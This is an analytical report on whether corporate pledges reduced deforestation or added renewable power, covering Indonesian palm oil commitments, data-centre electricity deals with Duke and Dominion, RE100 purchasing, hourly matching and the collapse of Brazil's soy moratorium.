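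Another possible bias is that companies may have dropped growers who cleared forest, which would leave them with suppliers that had good records even if no grower had changed. Stigler and colleagues show that this would push their estimate towards finding a benefit, so it can't explain why they found none. They also matched concessions with similar forest cover and clearing histories, looked at each island separately, and counted everything from 2013 onwards as the "after" period. Most of these checks gave the same answer.

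### If the commitments had already changed everyone

If the commitments had already influenced every grower by 2018, the method would miss the effect that the two groups shared. As a hypothetical example, if every plantation would have cleared 2% of its forest a year without any commitments, but promises by the largest companies led every grower to cut this to 0.5%, the true effect would be 1.5 percentage points. The method would estimate zero because the two groups would look the same.

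Many of the "uncommitted" plantations in the main test probably sold their oil through a refiner that had promised to refuse oil from cleared forest. Of the concessions that the researchers could classify, 46% had a committed mill owner, while 86% had a committed main buyer. Other uncommitted plantations may have supplied a committed company between 2013 and 2017 and stopped clearing forest then.

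Stigler and colleagues tried to address this by comparing committed concessions only with those that had neither a committed owner nor a committed buyer. They still found no effect, but there can't have been many concessions in that comparison group. They also tried comparison groups with no known link to a committed company. Some of these comparisons showed a large benefit, but only where the groups had already been on different trends beforehand.

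Auriga Nusantara, an Indonesian think tank, found that clearing for palm oil peaked at 314,937 hectares in 2012 and fell below 150,000 hectares in 2015, according to Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil*. Most companies adopted their commitments in 2013 and 2014, and on average they aimed to trace their oil to the mill only by the end of 2017. Clearing had therefore more than halved before most companies could identify a grower who broke the rule.

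Promises the companies couldn't yet enforce probably didn't cause most of such a large fall in clearing, though growers may have reacted to the announcements alone, especially after Wilmar's in December 2013. If the commitments did change the whole sector, they probably did more to keep clearing low after 2015 than to bring it down.

### Why earlier evidence looked better

Trase, an initiative that maps commodity supply chains, had reported a more encouraging result four years earlier. Between 2018 and 2020, exporters with commitments had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors, according to *Palm oil deforestation falls in Indonesia* (2022), a release from the Stockholm Environment Institute. Robert Heilmayr, who led the work and also co-wrote the 2026 study, called it "the first clear evidence" of a link between commitments and lower risk.

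The two results are compatible because Trase's risk measure counted past clearing on land that was now producing palm oil. Suppose one exporter bought from plantations that replaced forest in 2008, and another bought from plantations on old rubber land. The second exporter would have the lower measured risk even if neither group of growers had cleared anything since. A committed exporter could therefore get a low risk score by buying from plantations that had replaced little forest, without changing what any grower did.

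Trase's *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation* later compared exporters by annual clearing. It gives 0.27 hectares per 1,000 tonnes in 2021–2022 for exporters with commitments and 0.23 for those without. Committed exporters thus did slightly worse, although both figures are about 97% below the 2012 figure of 8.7 for the whole sector. The change from 2022 doesn't show that committed companies slipped, because the measures appear to differ.

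Research on certification had found a similar selection problem among the plantations that took part. Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues studied plantations certified by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (2018). They estimated that certified plantations lost 6.6% of their forest a year, a third less than the 9.8% they would have lost without certification. Unlike the later study of commitments, this one found an additional effect.

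But companies had mostly certified older plantations with little forest left. Carlson and colleagues report that by 2015, certified areas held less than 1% of the forest remaining inside Indonesia's palm oil plantations. Cutting deforestation there by a third could save very little forest. The researchers also found no effect of certification on the clearing of peatland forest or on fires.

### Farmers who had not heard of the rule

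Smallholders are a different test of the commitments because a company can influence them only if mills and brokers pass on its rule. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* describes a survey of 1,541 farm households in 73 Sumatran villages in 2021 and 2022. The researchers also interviewed 38 brokers and other intermediaries and 15 cooperatives.

Only 23% of the farmers could sell directly to a mill, and 42% didn't know which mill received their fruit. None of the 1,140 independent farmers knew of the restrictions in NDPE policies, compared with more than a quarter of the 401 farmers tied to a palm oil company through a cooperative. Only four of the 38 intermediaries knew even part of the rules.

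The farmers also had little reason to fear losing a buyer. Three quarters of those who knew their mill sold to one with some form of commitment, but the interviews revealed very little evidence of mills deliberately excluding farmers. Indonesia has more milling capacity than fruit to fill it, so mills compete for supplies and a strict mill risks running below capacity.

A commitment is unlikely to have changed the behaviour of farmers who didn't know about it, earned nothing extra by complying and could sell their fruit either way. A few may have been affected indirectly, since one intermediary said a company no longer accepted fruit from peatland.

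The clearing figures are consistent with this. Villages near committed mills lost 2% of their forest a year between 2001 and 2020, compared with 3.5% in other villages, but the difference was not statistically significant. The villages near committed mills had also started with less forest, which covered 19% of their land in 2000, compared with 36% in the others.

These findings don't explain the result for large plantations, whose managers are much more likely to know their buyers' policies. Industrial plantations account for about three quarters of the deforestation linked to palm oil in Indonesia. The survey suggests the commitments had little influence over most of the remaining deforestation, at least in these two provinces.

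### Prices, permits and the forest that was left

Three other explanations could account for the decline. Matthieu Stigler told UC Santa Barbara that the commitments had no effect beyond that of existing public policies. That claim goes further than his team's test, which compared two groups of plantations and did not measure the effect of any public policy.

Palm oil prices are the explanation with the best evidence. They were much lower in 2018–2020 than in 2001–2012, which made new plantations less profitable. A satellite study of 2001 to 2019 found that plantation expansion and forest loss closely followed prices, according to Nusantara Atlas' *Indonesian deforestation and plantation expansion slow* (2022). Stigler and colleagues also cite two studies that found that prices had a sizeable causal effect on clearing.

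However, prices can't easily explain why clearing stayed low after they began to rise in 2021. Trase recorded an 18% increase in clearing in 2022, but clearing was still lower than in any year from 2001 to 2020. Growers might need several years to resume clearing after a long pause, but by 2025 clearing for industrial palm oil was still only about a sixth of its 2008–2012 average. Something else probably kept clearing low, and the commitments are one possible cause. The 2026 study can't test this because its data end in 2020.

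Government restrictions are another possible explanation for the drop in clearing. Indonesia stopped issuing new concessions in primary forest and peatland in 2011, banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016, and paused permits for new palm oil plantations from 2018 to 2021. Critics say these rules had loopholes and were weakly enforced, and researchers using comparison groups have questioned how much forest the 2011 moratorium saved. Stigler and colleagues also studied only concessions that companies already held, and limits on new concessions can't directly explain why clearing fell there. Those limits may have done more to reduce total clearing nationwide.

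Many plantations also had little forest left. Committed concessions lost half of their forest between 2001 and 2012, leaving forest on only 11% of their land. Uncommitted concessions lost 54%, leaving forest on 10% of their land. This limited how many hectares either group could clear, but it doesn't by itself explain the fall in the clearing rate, which is a share of the forest still standing. If a plantation has half as much forest and clears half as many hectares, its rate stays the same. The remaining forest must also have been harder or less attractive to clear, perhaps because it stood on steep or wet ground.

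Across Indonesia, palm oil concessions still contain 2.4 million hectares of intact forest, according to Trase. At the average pace of 2018–2022, about 32,000 hectares a year, companies would need more than 70 years to clear it. Lack of forest therefore explains the record of the older plantations better than the record of the whole industry. Low prices probably explain much of the initial decline, but why clearing stayed low after 2021 is much less certain.

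### The 2020 deadlines and clearing since

Many companies had promised to end deforestation in their palm oil supply chains by 2020, and many missed the deadline. Eco-Business' *Palm oil industry failing to honour 2020 no-deforestation pledges* describes an assessment which found that 55% of producers applied their commitments to suppliers, but only 10% reported comprehensively on how they were preventing deforestation across their supply chains. This is compatible with the high compliance that Stigler and colleagues found, because the satellite data show that most suppliers had nearly stopped clearing, while the assessment shows that few companies could document what they had done about it.

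Clearing has continued since then. TheTreeMap's satellite data show 30,956 hectares of forest cleared for industrial palm oil in 2024 and 31,073 in 2025, according to Nusantara Atlas' *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*. Clearing in Papua rose from 3,510 to 7,333 hectares, offsetting declines in Sumatra and Kalimantan. Peatland conversion fell by 35%.

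Indonesia's palm oil industry added 101,120 hectares of plantations in 2025, and about 31% of that area replaced forest, up from about 25% in 2024. By this measure, palm oil looks much worse than Amazon soy did under the moratorium. The total area of forest replaced by palm oil in Indonesia is low mainly because companies are planting much less than they used to.

More of that clearing now supplies Indonesia's own market. SEI's *Two-thirds of palm oil deforestation in Indonesia linked to domestic demand* (2026) reports that Indonesians used more than half of the country's palm oil in 2024, partly as biodiesel. The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom together took only 9% of Indonesia's production in 2022, according to Trase. Companies with commitments handled 98% of that trade. The consumers campaigners had mobilised therefore made up little of the market and were already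 buying almost entirely from committed companies.

Forest loss from all causes rose much faster, from 261,575 hectares in 2024 to 433,751 in 2025, according to Auriga Nusantara's figures in The Star's *Indonesian forest loss surges by 66% in 2025* (2026). Industrial palm oil accounted for roughly 7% of the 2025 total. Palm oil companies' restraint may have helped keep that share low, but it could also be low because other industries and government projects were clearing much more land.

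### Why soy and palm oil may differ

Traders' pledges seem to have saved forest in the Amazon, but researchers have found no comparable effect in Indonesia. The two cases differ in several ways, and researchers have tested only some of them.

| Difference | Amazon soy | Indonesian palm oil | Has anyone tested whether it matters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 90% of the crop | 86% of classified concessions, by main buyer | Only in a model of the soy market |
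| Monitoring | One shared list of blocked farms | Separate checks by each company | Yes for soy; only indirectly for palm oil |
| Timing | Began while clearing was still fast | In full operation after clearing had collapsed | Partly, by comparing plantations with more and less forest |
| State support | Public clearing record and property registry | Limits on new permits and peat clearing | Registry tested for soy; no equivalent test for palm oil |

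Coverage is probably not the main reason, since it looks similar in the two cases. It may be less effective in palm oil, where refiners have trouble tracing fruit to the farm, but that is conjecture.

The evidence on monitoring is better because the soy study tested it and found a larger effect in monitored areas. For palm oil, Stigler and colleagues compared companies whose policies met all of the study's quality criteria with companies whose policies met only some, and found no clear advantage. Better checks may still have helped, but there was little clearing to prevent in those years.

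Timing seems the most convincing explanation. The Amazon was still losing forest quickly when the moratorium began, so the traders' rule had plenty of clearing to prevent. Most palm oil companies began enforcing their commitments only after clearing had almost stopped. Stigler and colleagues looked for a larger effect in concessions that still had more forest, but there were few of these and the results were inconclusive. They hypothesize that the commitments could matter more when clearing becomes profitable again.

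Brazil's public records helped the soy traders. In Indonesia, the researchers had to assemble a map of concessions from audits, government data, campaigners' reports and companies' own files. A complete public map might have made the commitments easier to enforce, but the soy results don't show how much forest it would have saved.

The studies also used different comparisons. The soy researchers compared the Amazon, where the pact applied, with the Cerrado, where it did not, so their estimate includes changes by Amazon landowners who never sold to a signatory. The palm oil researchers compared growers within a single industry, where uncommitted growers may have responded to the same pressure. If the soy researchers had compared signatories' suppliers with other Amazon farms, they might have found a smaller effect too. Repeating the soy method in Indonesia would be difficult because palm oil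 companies usually apply their commitments everywhere they operate, so there is no obvious region to use as a comparison.

A new rise in clearing would provide a better test. Hanung (2026) reports in *Biodiesel push risks reviving palm oil deforestation* that the Indonesian government is considering turning millions of hectares of "degraded forests" into plantations to produce more biodiesel. If it does, researchers could see whether growers who supply committed companies clear less forest than other growers. They would need to record who buys from each grower before the expansion begins, to distinguish growers who changed their behaviour from those who only changed buyers.

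## Whether electricity suppliers changed

The companies behind many of the data centres in North Carolina and Virginia have promised to run on renewable electricity. A boom in demand is now testing those commitments, as data centre operators there want far more power than the utilities expected a few years ago. The largest utilities in the two states, Duke Energy and Dominion, have responded with special tariffs and new solar farms. Both are also planning large new gas plants, and Duke wants to delay closing some of its coal plants.

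### What data-centre owners got from Duke

Data-centre owners in North Carolina couldn't switch to a cleaner supplier. Duke has a monopoly, and a solar developer there can't sell power directly to Apple or Google, according to pv magazine's *Duke to build a 61 MW PV plant in North Carolina* (2015). Apple built its own solar farms instead, and Google and others pressed Duke to offer renewable power.

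Duke Energy (2013) announced in December that state regulators had approved the Green Source Rider, an experimental tariff for data centres, factories and other large customers. The tariff let them match the electricity used by a new or expanded site with renewable power. DatacenterDynamics reported that this power would not count towards the share of renewables that state law already required Duke to supply. Without that condition, Google could have paid for solar power that Duke had to provide anyway.

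The first project came almost two years later, when Duke announced a 61-megawatt solar plant to serve Google's expanding data centre in Caldwell County. Google had helped create the tariff and choose the project, and Duke's other customers paid nothing towards it. This is probably the clearest case of a data-centre owner getting Duke to add a plant it wouldn't otherwise have built. The idea also spread, and ten states had adopted similar programmes, according to Google's *Creating new pathways for buying renewable energy*.

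Duke also announced a $500 million investment in renewable energy, its largest yet. Google, Apple and Facebook had been asking it for more renewable power for several years, according to Data Center Knowledge's *Lobbied by Google, Apple, Duke Pumps $500M into Renewable Energy*. Their pressure may well have contributed, but Duke also had to meet a state mandate, so the whole sum can't be attributed to their pledges.

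A 2021 state law made additional effects even harder to show. It required Duke to cut its carbon pollution by at least 95% by 2050, which meant building a lot of solar whether or not any customer sponsored it. Duke then proposed a tariff called Green Source Advantage Choice, under which large customers would pay extra towards solar farms that the law already required it to build. In *North Carolina approves Duke Energy's controversial green tariff plan*, Ouzts describes the 18 months of argument that followed. Google and the US Department of Defense were among the customers that raised the problem, and Duke University, which has no connection to the utility, said it wouldn't take part. Some other businesses said that helping to pay for the state's transition was enough for them.

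Duke's compromise lets customers speed up some solar farms by about two years. This option covers only 1 gigawatt over ten years, out of a 5-gigawatt programme. Clean energy advocates argued that customers who sign up for the other 4 gigawatts are only "subsidizing what Duke was going to do anyway", as the environmental lawyer Nick Jimenez put it. Even in the accelerated gigawatt, a solar farm that opens in 2028 instead of 2030 provides only two extra years of solar power, not the decades for which it will run, and Duke can later count it towards its legal obligation. The regulators approved the tariff in July 2024.

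In March, Duke Energy (2026) said that a simpler version, Green Source Advantage Express, had passed its first enrolment targets. This shows that customers want to match their electricity use with new solar farms, but Duke might have built the same farms without them.

### More gas alongside the solar

Gas supplied about 41% of North Carolina's electricity in 2023, while coal and renewables each supplied about 15%, according to Business North Carolina. Duke Energy's plans for North and South Carolina have since moved further towards gas. The table compares the company's last two plans, using figures from the *2025 Carolinas Resource Plan* (2025).

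| New capacity | 2023 plan | 2025 plan |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 8,200 MW by 2031 | 7,900 MW by 2033 |
| Batteries | 3,040 MW by 2033 | 4,740 MW by 2033 |
| Large gas plants (combined cycle) | 6,800 MW by 2033 | 6,825 MW by 2033 |
| Gas turbines for peak demand | 2,125 MW by 2031 | 2,825 MW by 2033 |
| Onshore wind | 1,200 MW by 2033 | No need before 2040 |
| Offshore wind | 2,400 MW by 2035 | No need before 2040 |
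| Nuclear | 600 MW by 2035, 1,117 MW by 2037 | Early development work only |

Duke now plans slightly less solar, over a later period, and about 725 megawatts more gas than before. It has also put off wind power for at least 15 years. Batteries are the main improvement. Axios' *Duke Energy plan will delay coal retirements and study more nuclear plants* (2025) reports that some coal plants would close later than planned. Carbon emissions would rise in the short term under the plan, according to the Charlotte radio station WFAE (2026), which covered a public hearing on it in March. State regulators have until 31 December 2026 to rule on the plan.

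Duke expects its customers' energy needs to grow eight times as fast over the next 15 years as over the last 15. Data centres are only one reason, along with new factories and a growing population. Changes in federal and state policy have also influenced Duke's plan.

Dominion's record is similar. It agreed to add 300 megawatts of solar for Facebook, on top of its own goal of getting 15% of its electricity from renewables by 2025. Facebook's payments for the certificates would help cover the higher cost of the solar power, according to the blog Bacon's Rebellion. In 2019, Dominion opened a solar farm for Facebook that can supply about 5,000 homes at its peak (Andrews, 2025, *Dominion plans more natural gas, solar in 20-year forecast*). Dominion also has an experimental tariff for carbon-free or renewable supply. A 2020 state law lets certain customers register as "accelerated renewable energy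 buyers", a status that the Virginia State Corporation Commission oversees.

But 300 megawatts is tiny compared with the 70,000 megawatts that data centre developers have requested from Dominion, nearly three times the utility's record peak demand (JoJack, 2026, *Dominion prepares for 70,000 MW in data center demand*). Many of these data centres may never open, since a developer can apply for power in several places and build in only one.

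Dominion says most of its new capacity will be renewable. It expects to add about 33 gigawatts over 20 years, of which 53% would be solar, 25% gas, 10% wind, and the rest batteries and small nuclear reactors, according to WHRO (2025). Those shares overstate how much of the new electricity would come from solar, because solar farms produce nothing at night. If the solar farms average a quarter of their full output and the gas plants 60%, the 17.5 gigawatts of solar would supply 4.4 gigawatts on average and the 8.25 gigawatts of gas would supply 5, so gas would produce more electricity from about half the capacity. Over the next five years Dominion also plans to spend more on gas plants (18% of its budget) than on solar (13%), according to GreentechLead's *Dominion Energy Unveils $65 bn Capital Plan for 2026–2030*.

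Some of this gas is for the signatories' own data centres, which draw on the shared grid at every hour. A company can meet its renewable pledge in full while its demand gives the utility a reason to build a gas plant. Without the pledges, Duke and Dominion would probably have built somewhat less solar, but growth in the signatories' electricity use has almost certainly affected the two utilities' construction plans more than the pledges have.

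### How a purchase can lead to a new plant

Companies make most renewable purchases by buying certificates or signing long-term contracts, rather than through a special tariff. Certificates and contracts have very different effects on how much new renewable generation gets built. The figures in the next examples are invented.

Suppose a ten-year-old wind farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year, sells its power for $30 per megawatt-hour and spends $10 of that on running costs. That leaves $2 million a year. A data-centre owner buys all of its certificates for $2 each, which adds $200,000, but the wind farm would have run anyway. The money could matter if the wind farm was about to close or needed expensive repairs, but otherwise the purchase has no direct effect on how much renewable power the grid gets.

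The buyer can still report a large cut in emissions. Most companies follow the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, an accounting standard under which they report their electricity emissions in two ways. The location-based figure uses the average for the local grid, and the market-based figure uses the power a company has bought or holds certificates for. If the data centre's grid emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. The certificates reduce its market-based emissions to zero for $5 a tonne, although every power plant on the grid runs as before. Bjørn, Lloyd and colleagues (2022) found that certificates had inflated the progress reported by companies with climate targets in this way.

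A long-term contract works by changing what a bank will lend. Suppose a developer wants to build a solar farm for $100 million. It would produce 250,000 megawatt-hours a year and cost $2 million a year to run. The developer expects to sell the power for about $40 per megawatt-hour, but the price could fall to $25. The bank lends only what the developer could repay at the lowest likely price, over 15 years at 6% interest. Under those terms the loan is 9.71 times the cash left each year after running costs:

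loan = yearly cash × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) / 0.06

Investors will put in $40 million, so the developer needs a loan of at least $60 million.

| | No long-term buyer | Certificates sold for 15 years at $2 | Power purchase agreement at $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price the bank can rely on, per MWh | $25 | $27 | $36 |
| Cash left each year | $4.25 million | $4.75 million | $7 million |
| Loan | $41 million | $46 million | $68 million |
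| Needed from investors | $59 million | $54 million | $32 million |

Only the power purchase agreement gets the solar farm built, even though its price is lower than the $40 the developer hoped for, because the bank cares more about certainty than about the extra $4. Certificates help a little, and they would have been enough if investors had been willing to put in $55 million. But the certificate column assumes a buyer who commits for 15 years. A bank would give much less weight to certificates that the developer has to find a buyer for every year.

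Even the agreement may have no additional effect. If a utility would have signed a similar contract a month later, the data-centre owner only signed sooner. If the local grid has room for only one more solar farm, this one may displace an equally good one.

### How much building voluntary buyers caused

Researchers agree much more about certificates than about contracts. In several studies, they modelled the finances of individual projects and concluded that income from certificates seldom decides whether a developer builds. By 2022, most scholars thought long-term contracts did have an effect. Xu, Ricks and colleagues (2024) then modelled the whole grid rather than individual projects. In their model, projects contracted by voluntary buyers mostly replaced projects that other buyers would have supported, so the contracts added no renewable capacity overall.

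The most detailed reply is *Impacts of Voluntary Renewable Energy Demand on Deployment*, a study for the EPA by O'Shaughnessy (2025). He argues that grid models assume developers build plants and sell the power at market prices, which few do. In 2023, less than 10% of new renewable capacity, excluding installations on customers' own sites, opened without a long-term contract. Developers also run on thin margins, so he thinks losing billions of dollars of income must reduce what they build.

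His estimate starts with the income from certificates. Voluntary buyers in the United States spent about $2.7 billion to $4.9 billion on them between 2014 and 2023, which raised the revenues of the projects that sold them by about 8–14%. He then assumes that each 1% rise in revenue leads developers to supply 2–3% more renewable power. Together, these figures imply that certificates drove 17–43% of the renewable power built outside state mandates. That power made up about 41% of the total, so certificates would have driven 7–18% of all US renewable deployment over the decade. For an upper estimate, he assumes that none of the power sold under voluntary buyers' long-term contracts would have found another buyer, which raises the range to 18–25%.

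The weakest part of this calculation is the assumption about how strongly developers respond to revenue. It comes from a single earlier study of certificates that state mandates required utilities to buy. If developers increased supply by 0.5% for each 1% increase in revenue, certificates would have driven only 2–3% of deployment.

O'Shaughnessy is also careful to write that voluntary demand "drove" this deployment, not that the deployment wouldn't have happened without it. He credits a company whose contract gets a solar farm built, even if another buyer was ready to sign. He acknowledges that his method therefore can't measure what this reference calls the additional effect. Outside experts reviewed the study, but it isn't a disinterested source because it had support from EPA's Green Power Partnership, which encourages companies to buy renewable power voluntarily.

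His data on contracts are more useful for judging what buyers achieved. At least 230 voluntary buyers had signed long-term contracts for 72 gigawatts of US wind and solar power by the end of 2024. Such contracts supported about a third of the off-site capacity that opened in 2023. Voluntary buyers accepted a fixed price in 73% of their contracts, compared with 56% for electricity retailers. The fixed price secures the loan in the solar farm example. Utilities could have replaced some of these buyers, but it is hard to believe they would have replaced all of them on equally good terms.

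The contracts therefore probably added some new capacity, but much less than one megawatt for each megawatt signed. Researchers measured the soy moratorium's effect by comparing places with and without the pledge, but nobody has done this for the electricity contracts. O'Shaughnessy doubts that anyone could, partly because many other things influence where developers build.

### What RE100 members bought

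RE100's members are moving towards the kinds of purchase with the weakest evidence behind them. As of its latest disclosure report, in May 2025, they used 583 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, about as much as South Korea. The Climate Group figures below show, in terawatt-hours, how members obtained most of their renewable power.

| How members obtained renewable power | 2022 report | 2023 report | 2024 report |
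|---|---|---|---|
| Unbundled certificates | 73 | 96 | 108 |
| Retail contracts with electricity suppliers | 36 | 56 | 80 |
| Power purchase agreements | 64 | 73 | 75 |
| Agreements as a share of all renewable power | 35% | 31% | 27% |

Electricity bought through power purchase agreements grew by 11 terawatt-hours in two years, while certificates grew by 35 and retail contracts by 44. One reason agreements grew less is that RE100 has recruited heavily in Asia, where they are often hard to get. New members don't explain the whole difference, though, because the 305 companies that reported in all three years got hardly any more power from agreements in the last year than in the first.

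The same 305 companies increased their electricity use by just over 12% in two years, while the share RE100 recognised as renewable rose from 41% to 44%. The amount with no recognised renewable source also rose, from 59 units to about 63 for every 100 units the companies used at the start.

The companies' own figures, which include purchases that RE100 couldn't check, give a better result. They claimed that 48% of their electricity was renewable at first and 58% later, which would mean that their non-renewable electricity fell from 52 units to 47. Mergers and sales changed the size of at least 88 of the companies, so neither calculation is exact.

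Other figures are more encouraging. In one year, members' renewable share rose from 25% to 36% in Japan and from 23% to 39% in India, both difficult places to buy renewable power. The share of purchases that came from plants less than 15 years old rose from 53% to 63%. Climate Group thinks this was because members were preparing for RE100's new limit on plant age, though some of the rise may come from members reporting plant ages they had previously left out.

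### Whether RE100 changed government policy

RE100 also tries to change the rules for buying electricity. These efforts may matter more than its members' purchases, because a new law or tariff can also help companies that never joined. Climate Group says RE100 positively influenced more than five policies, targets and tariffs in 2025.

China is RE100's best example of its influence. The country's green electricity certificates had two faults. A wind or solar project could also sell carbon offsets for the same power, and the certificates never expired. RE100 began discussing the scheme with a Chinese government-backed institute in 2017 and published an assessment in 2020. China then gave certificates a two-year life and made projects choose between certificates and offsets. In May 2025 the institute and Climate Group jointly announced that the scheme met RE100's standard. The changes match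 RE100's specific complaints, so its claim to have influenced them is believable. They made companies' claims about using renewable electricity more reliable, but did not in themselves add any renewable capacity.

South Korea is a more important case, but the evidence that buyers brought about change is weaker there. More RE100 members report difficulty buying renewable power in South Korea than in any other country, and only 4% of those operating there buy entirely renewable power in the country. In May 2025 RE100's head, Ollie Wilson, called on Korean television for renewables to supply at least 33% of the country's electricity by 2030. The next month the new president, Lee Jae-myung, mentioned RE100 in his inaugural speech. His government has since prioritized reaching 100 gigawatts of renewable capacity by 2030. It has also removed the minimum size for on-site power purchase agreements,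 as RE100 had recommended.

Lee gave other reasons for his policy in the same speech, including the cost of imported energy, and he might have set a similar target without RE100. The change to the rules on agreements is easier to connect with RE100, which had asked for that specific reform. Neither the policy nor the rule change has yet solved the members' problem. Chun Seung Yang of the Korea Sustainability Investing Forum still describes the country as one of RE100's hardest markets, with high costs and a crowded grid.

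Taiwan and Thailand introduced green tariffs in 2025. Climate Group says Taiwan's tariff followed its recommendations. Thailand's first tariff supplies power from existing state-run plants, so buying through it, like buying certificates from an old wind farm, does little to get new plants built. A second tariff, planned for 2026, is meant to use new plants. In Indonesia, the only result RE100 cites is a parliamentary discussion of its report. All these accounts come from a document that Climate Group wrote partly to recruit members, and governments might describe the same decisions differently.

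### Contracts in the AI boom

Five data-centre owners (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) accounted for more than half of corporate renewable demand in 2023, according to O'Shaughnessy. All five have promised to match their electricity use with renewable or carbon-free power. If they keep those promises, the growth of AI should bring more contracts for new plants along with more demand. He cites one forecast that data centres could add between 50 and 250 terawatt-hours of US demand from 2023 to 2030. A range that wide makes it hard for a utility to know how much to build.

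So far, however, the contracts haven't kept pace with the boom. Companies around the world announced deals for 55.9 gigawatts of clean power in 2025, 10% less than the year before and the first fall in nearly a decade. These figures come from the research firm BloombergNEF, which blamed the fall on power prices and uncertain policy (Grover, 2026, *India, South Korea Dent APAC Renewable PPAs as Global Corporate Volumes Fall*). The US voluntary market still grew 17% that year, to 380 terawatt-hours, according to S&P Global. That market includes certificates and older contracts, so it can grow while companies sign fewer contracts for new plants.

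Data-centre owners have also turned to nuclear power, which runs day and night. In 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that its owner planned to restart, and Amazon and Google made agreements with developers of small reactors. A pledge that specifies a technology can exclude purchases that serve its purpose better. RE100, for example, doesn't recognise nuclear power, so Microsoft's purchase wouldn't raise Microsoft's score. But reopening a closed reactor with a guaranteed buyer is more likely to change how much fossil fuel a grid uses than buying certificates from an old dam, which RE100 may count.

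Duke's customers have tried to get something similar. In May 2024 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor agreed with Duke to work on a "Clean Transition Tariff", which could pay for small reactors or for solar farms with batteries. Maggie Shober of the Southern Alliance for Clean Energy pointed out that this was only an agreement to talk. Duke's next plan, in 2025, dropped its earlier dates for new reactors and kept only the early development work.

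### Matching by the year or by the hour

Critics of yearly matching, which RE100 and most companies use, want buyers to match their electricity use with renewable power hour by hour. Suppose a data centre runs at a constant 100 megawatts and so uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day. Its owner pays for a new solar farm on the same grid, and the farm produces the same amount each day, all within eight hours. The data centre is 100% renewable by yearly accounting but 33% renewable by hourly accounting, because the solar farm covers its use for only eight hours out of 24.

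For the other 16 hours, the data centre draws 1,600 megawatt-hours from the grid. If this power comes from gas plants that emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, it adds 640 tonnes a day. But the solar farm also sends 1,600 spare megawatt-hours to the grid during the day. The net effect on emissions depends on which plants cut their output in response.

- If gas plants turn down, the spare solar power avoids 640 tonnes, and yearly matching has cancelled out the data centre's emissions.
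- If the grid already has more solar power than it can use at noon, other solar farms turn down instead. The spare power then avoids nothing, and the data centre adds 640 tonnes a day despite its 100% score.

Yearly matching works less well as solar farms spread. Hourly matching would push a data centre's owner to pay for batteries, wind or nuclear power that can cover the night. In the grid model by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, hourly matching brought in new clean plants and reduced emissions, while yearly matching had little effect. However, hourly matching cost buyers considerably more.

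The main objection is cost. If hourly matching is too expensive, some companies may buy less renewable power or give up their targets, so a strict rule that few buyers accept could achieve less than a looser one that many accept. Other critics say that hourly matching is the wrong goal because it ignores how much emissions a project avoids. If the same solar farm stood on a distant grid where it replaced coal at 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour, it would avoid 2,160 tonnes a day, more than twice the 960 tonnes that the data centre would cause if it ran on gas around the clock. Yet the data centre's owner would score zero under hourly matching on its own grid. Amazon and Meta have supported accounting by avoided emissions, while Google has set itself an hourly goal. Both approaches have to assume that the solar farm was built because of the buyer. If another buyer would have paid for it, neither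 calculation measures a real reduction in emissions.

The dispute now centres on the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, which is revising its rules for electricity. Climate Group describes four positions: match purchases with use over shorter periods, count the net effect of a company's purchases on emissions, keep the present system, or stop using market-based figures. In October 2025, the Protocol published a draft for comment that would move market-based reporting to hourly matching. Climate Group doesn't expect the revised standard before 2027, and says it could profoundly affect RE100's rules.

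Hourly matching makes more sense for large data-centre owners. They use power all night and can afford specialists to buy it, and utilities in Virginia and the Carolinas already cite their growth as one reason to build new gas plants. For a small company with a few offices, the extra cost and paperwork would probably achieve very little. The rule could apply only to companies above a certain level of electricity use and still cover most of the demand from AI.

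## How the soy pact ended, and what the law lets buyers agree

On 12 August 2026 Brazil's Supreme Court ruled that the Amazon soy moratorium was lawful. Most of the traders had left it seven months earlier, and the court also let states keep denying tax benefits to companies that take part in such pacts. The moratorium therefore collapsed without any court finding that the traders had broken the law.

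### What the growers objected to

Brazil's Forest Code generally lets landowners in the Amazon forest clear up to a fifth of their property. The moratorium made soy from newly cleared land ineligible even if the farmer had every permit. In AgriBrasilis' *Soy Moratorium Restricts Market Access for Those Complying With the Forest Code* (2026), Rodrigo Gomes Bressane, the legal manager of Mato Grosso's farm federation, Famato, accepts that a company may set its own buying policy. He objects that companies with a large share of the market adopted one policy together, so that a private rule stricter than the law determined who could sell. He adds that farmers had no comparable part in writing it.

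According to Dino, the Supreme Court justice in charge of the case, Mato Grosso's government also argued that poorer municipalities in the Amazon suffer when landowners can't use their land, and that the state was entitled to correct this.

The usual reply is that permission to clear land doesn't oblige anyone to buy what grows there. Four left-wing parties challenged the state's law. Flávio Dino's first order in the case, *Medida Cautelar na Ação Direta de Inconstitucionalidade 7.774 Mato Grosso*, records their figures. These show that Amazon soy expanded from 1.64 million hectares in 2007/08 to 7.28 million in 2022/23, so the pact had hardly stopped the industry from growing.

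That is a good answer to the claim that the moratorium held back Mato Grosso's economy. It is a weaker answer to a farmer who had a legal right to clear a field and then found that buyers of about 90% of the region's crop would refuse the whole farm's soy. There were probably few such farmers, since soy farmers had little forest left that they could legally clear. But they had a lot to lose, which gave them good reason to organise, and they had allies in the state legislature and in Congress.

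The growers also used a weaker argument. Aprosoja, the soy growers' association, backed a study that concluded the pact had not reduced Amazon deforestation at all. The study contradicts the satellite research by Heilmayr's team, and academics and environmentalists told Repórter Brasil (2026) that its methods were flawed.

### Mato Grosso's tax law

Mato Grosso's law 12,709/2024 let companies stay in the moratorium but made staying expensive. It denied tax benefits and grants of public land to any company in an agreement, treaty or "any other forms of commitments" that restrict farming on land that environmental law doesn't protect. A company in breach would immediately lose its benefits and have to repay any it had wrongly received that year. Another clause, covering one of the state's incentive programmes, targeted pacts that excluded the entire output of legally operating farms. The moratorium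 did this whenever it blocked a property because of one legally cleared field.

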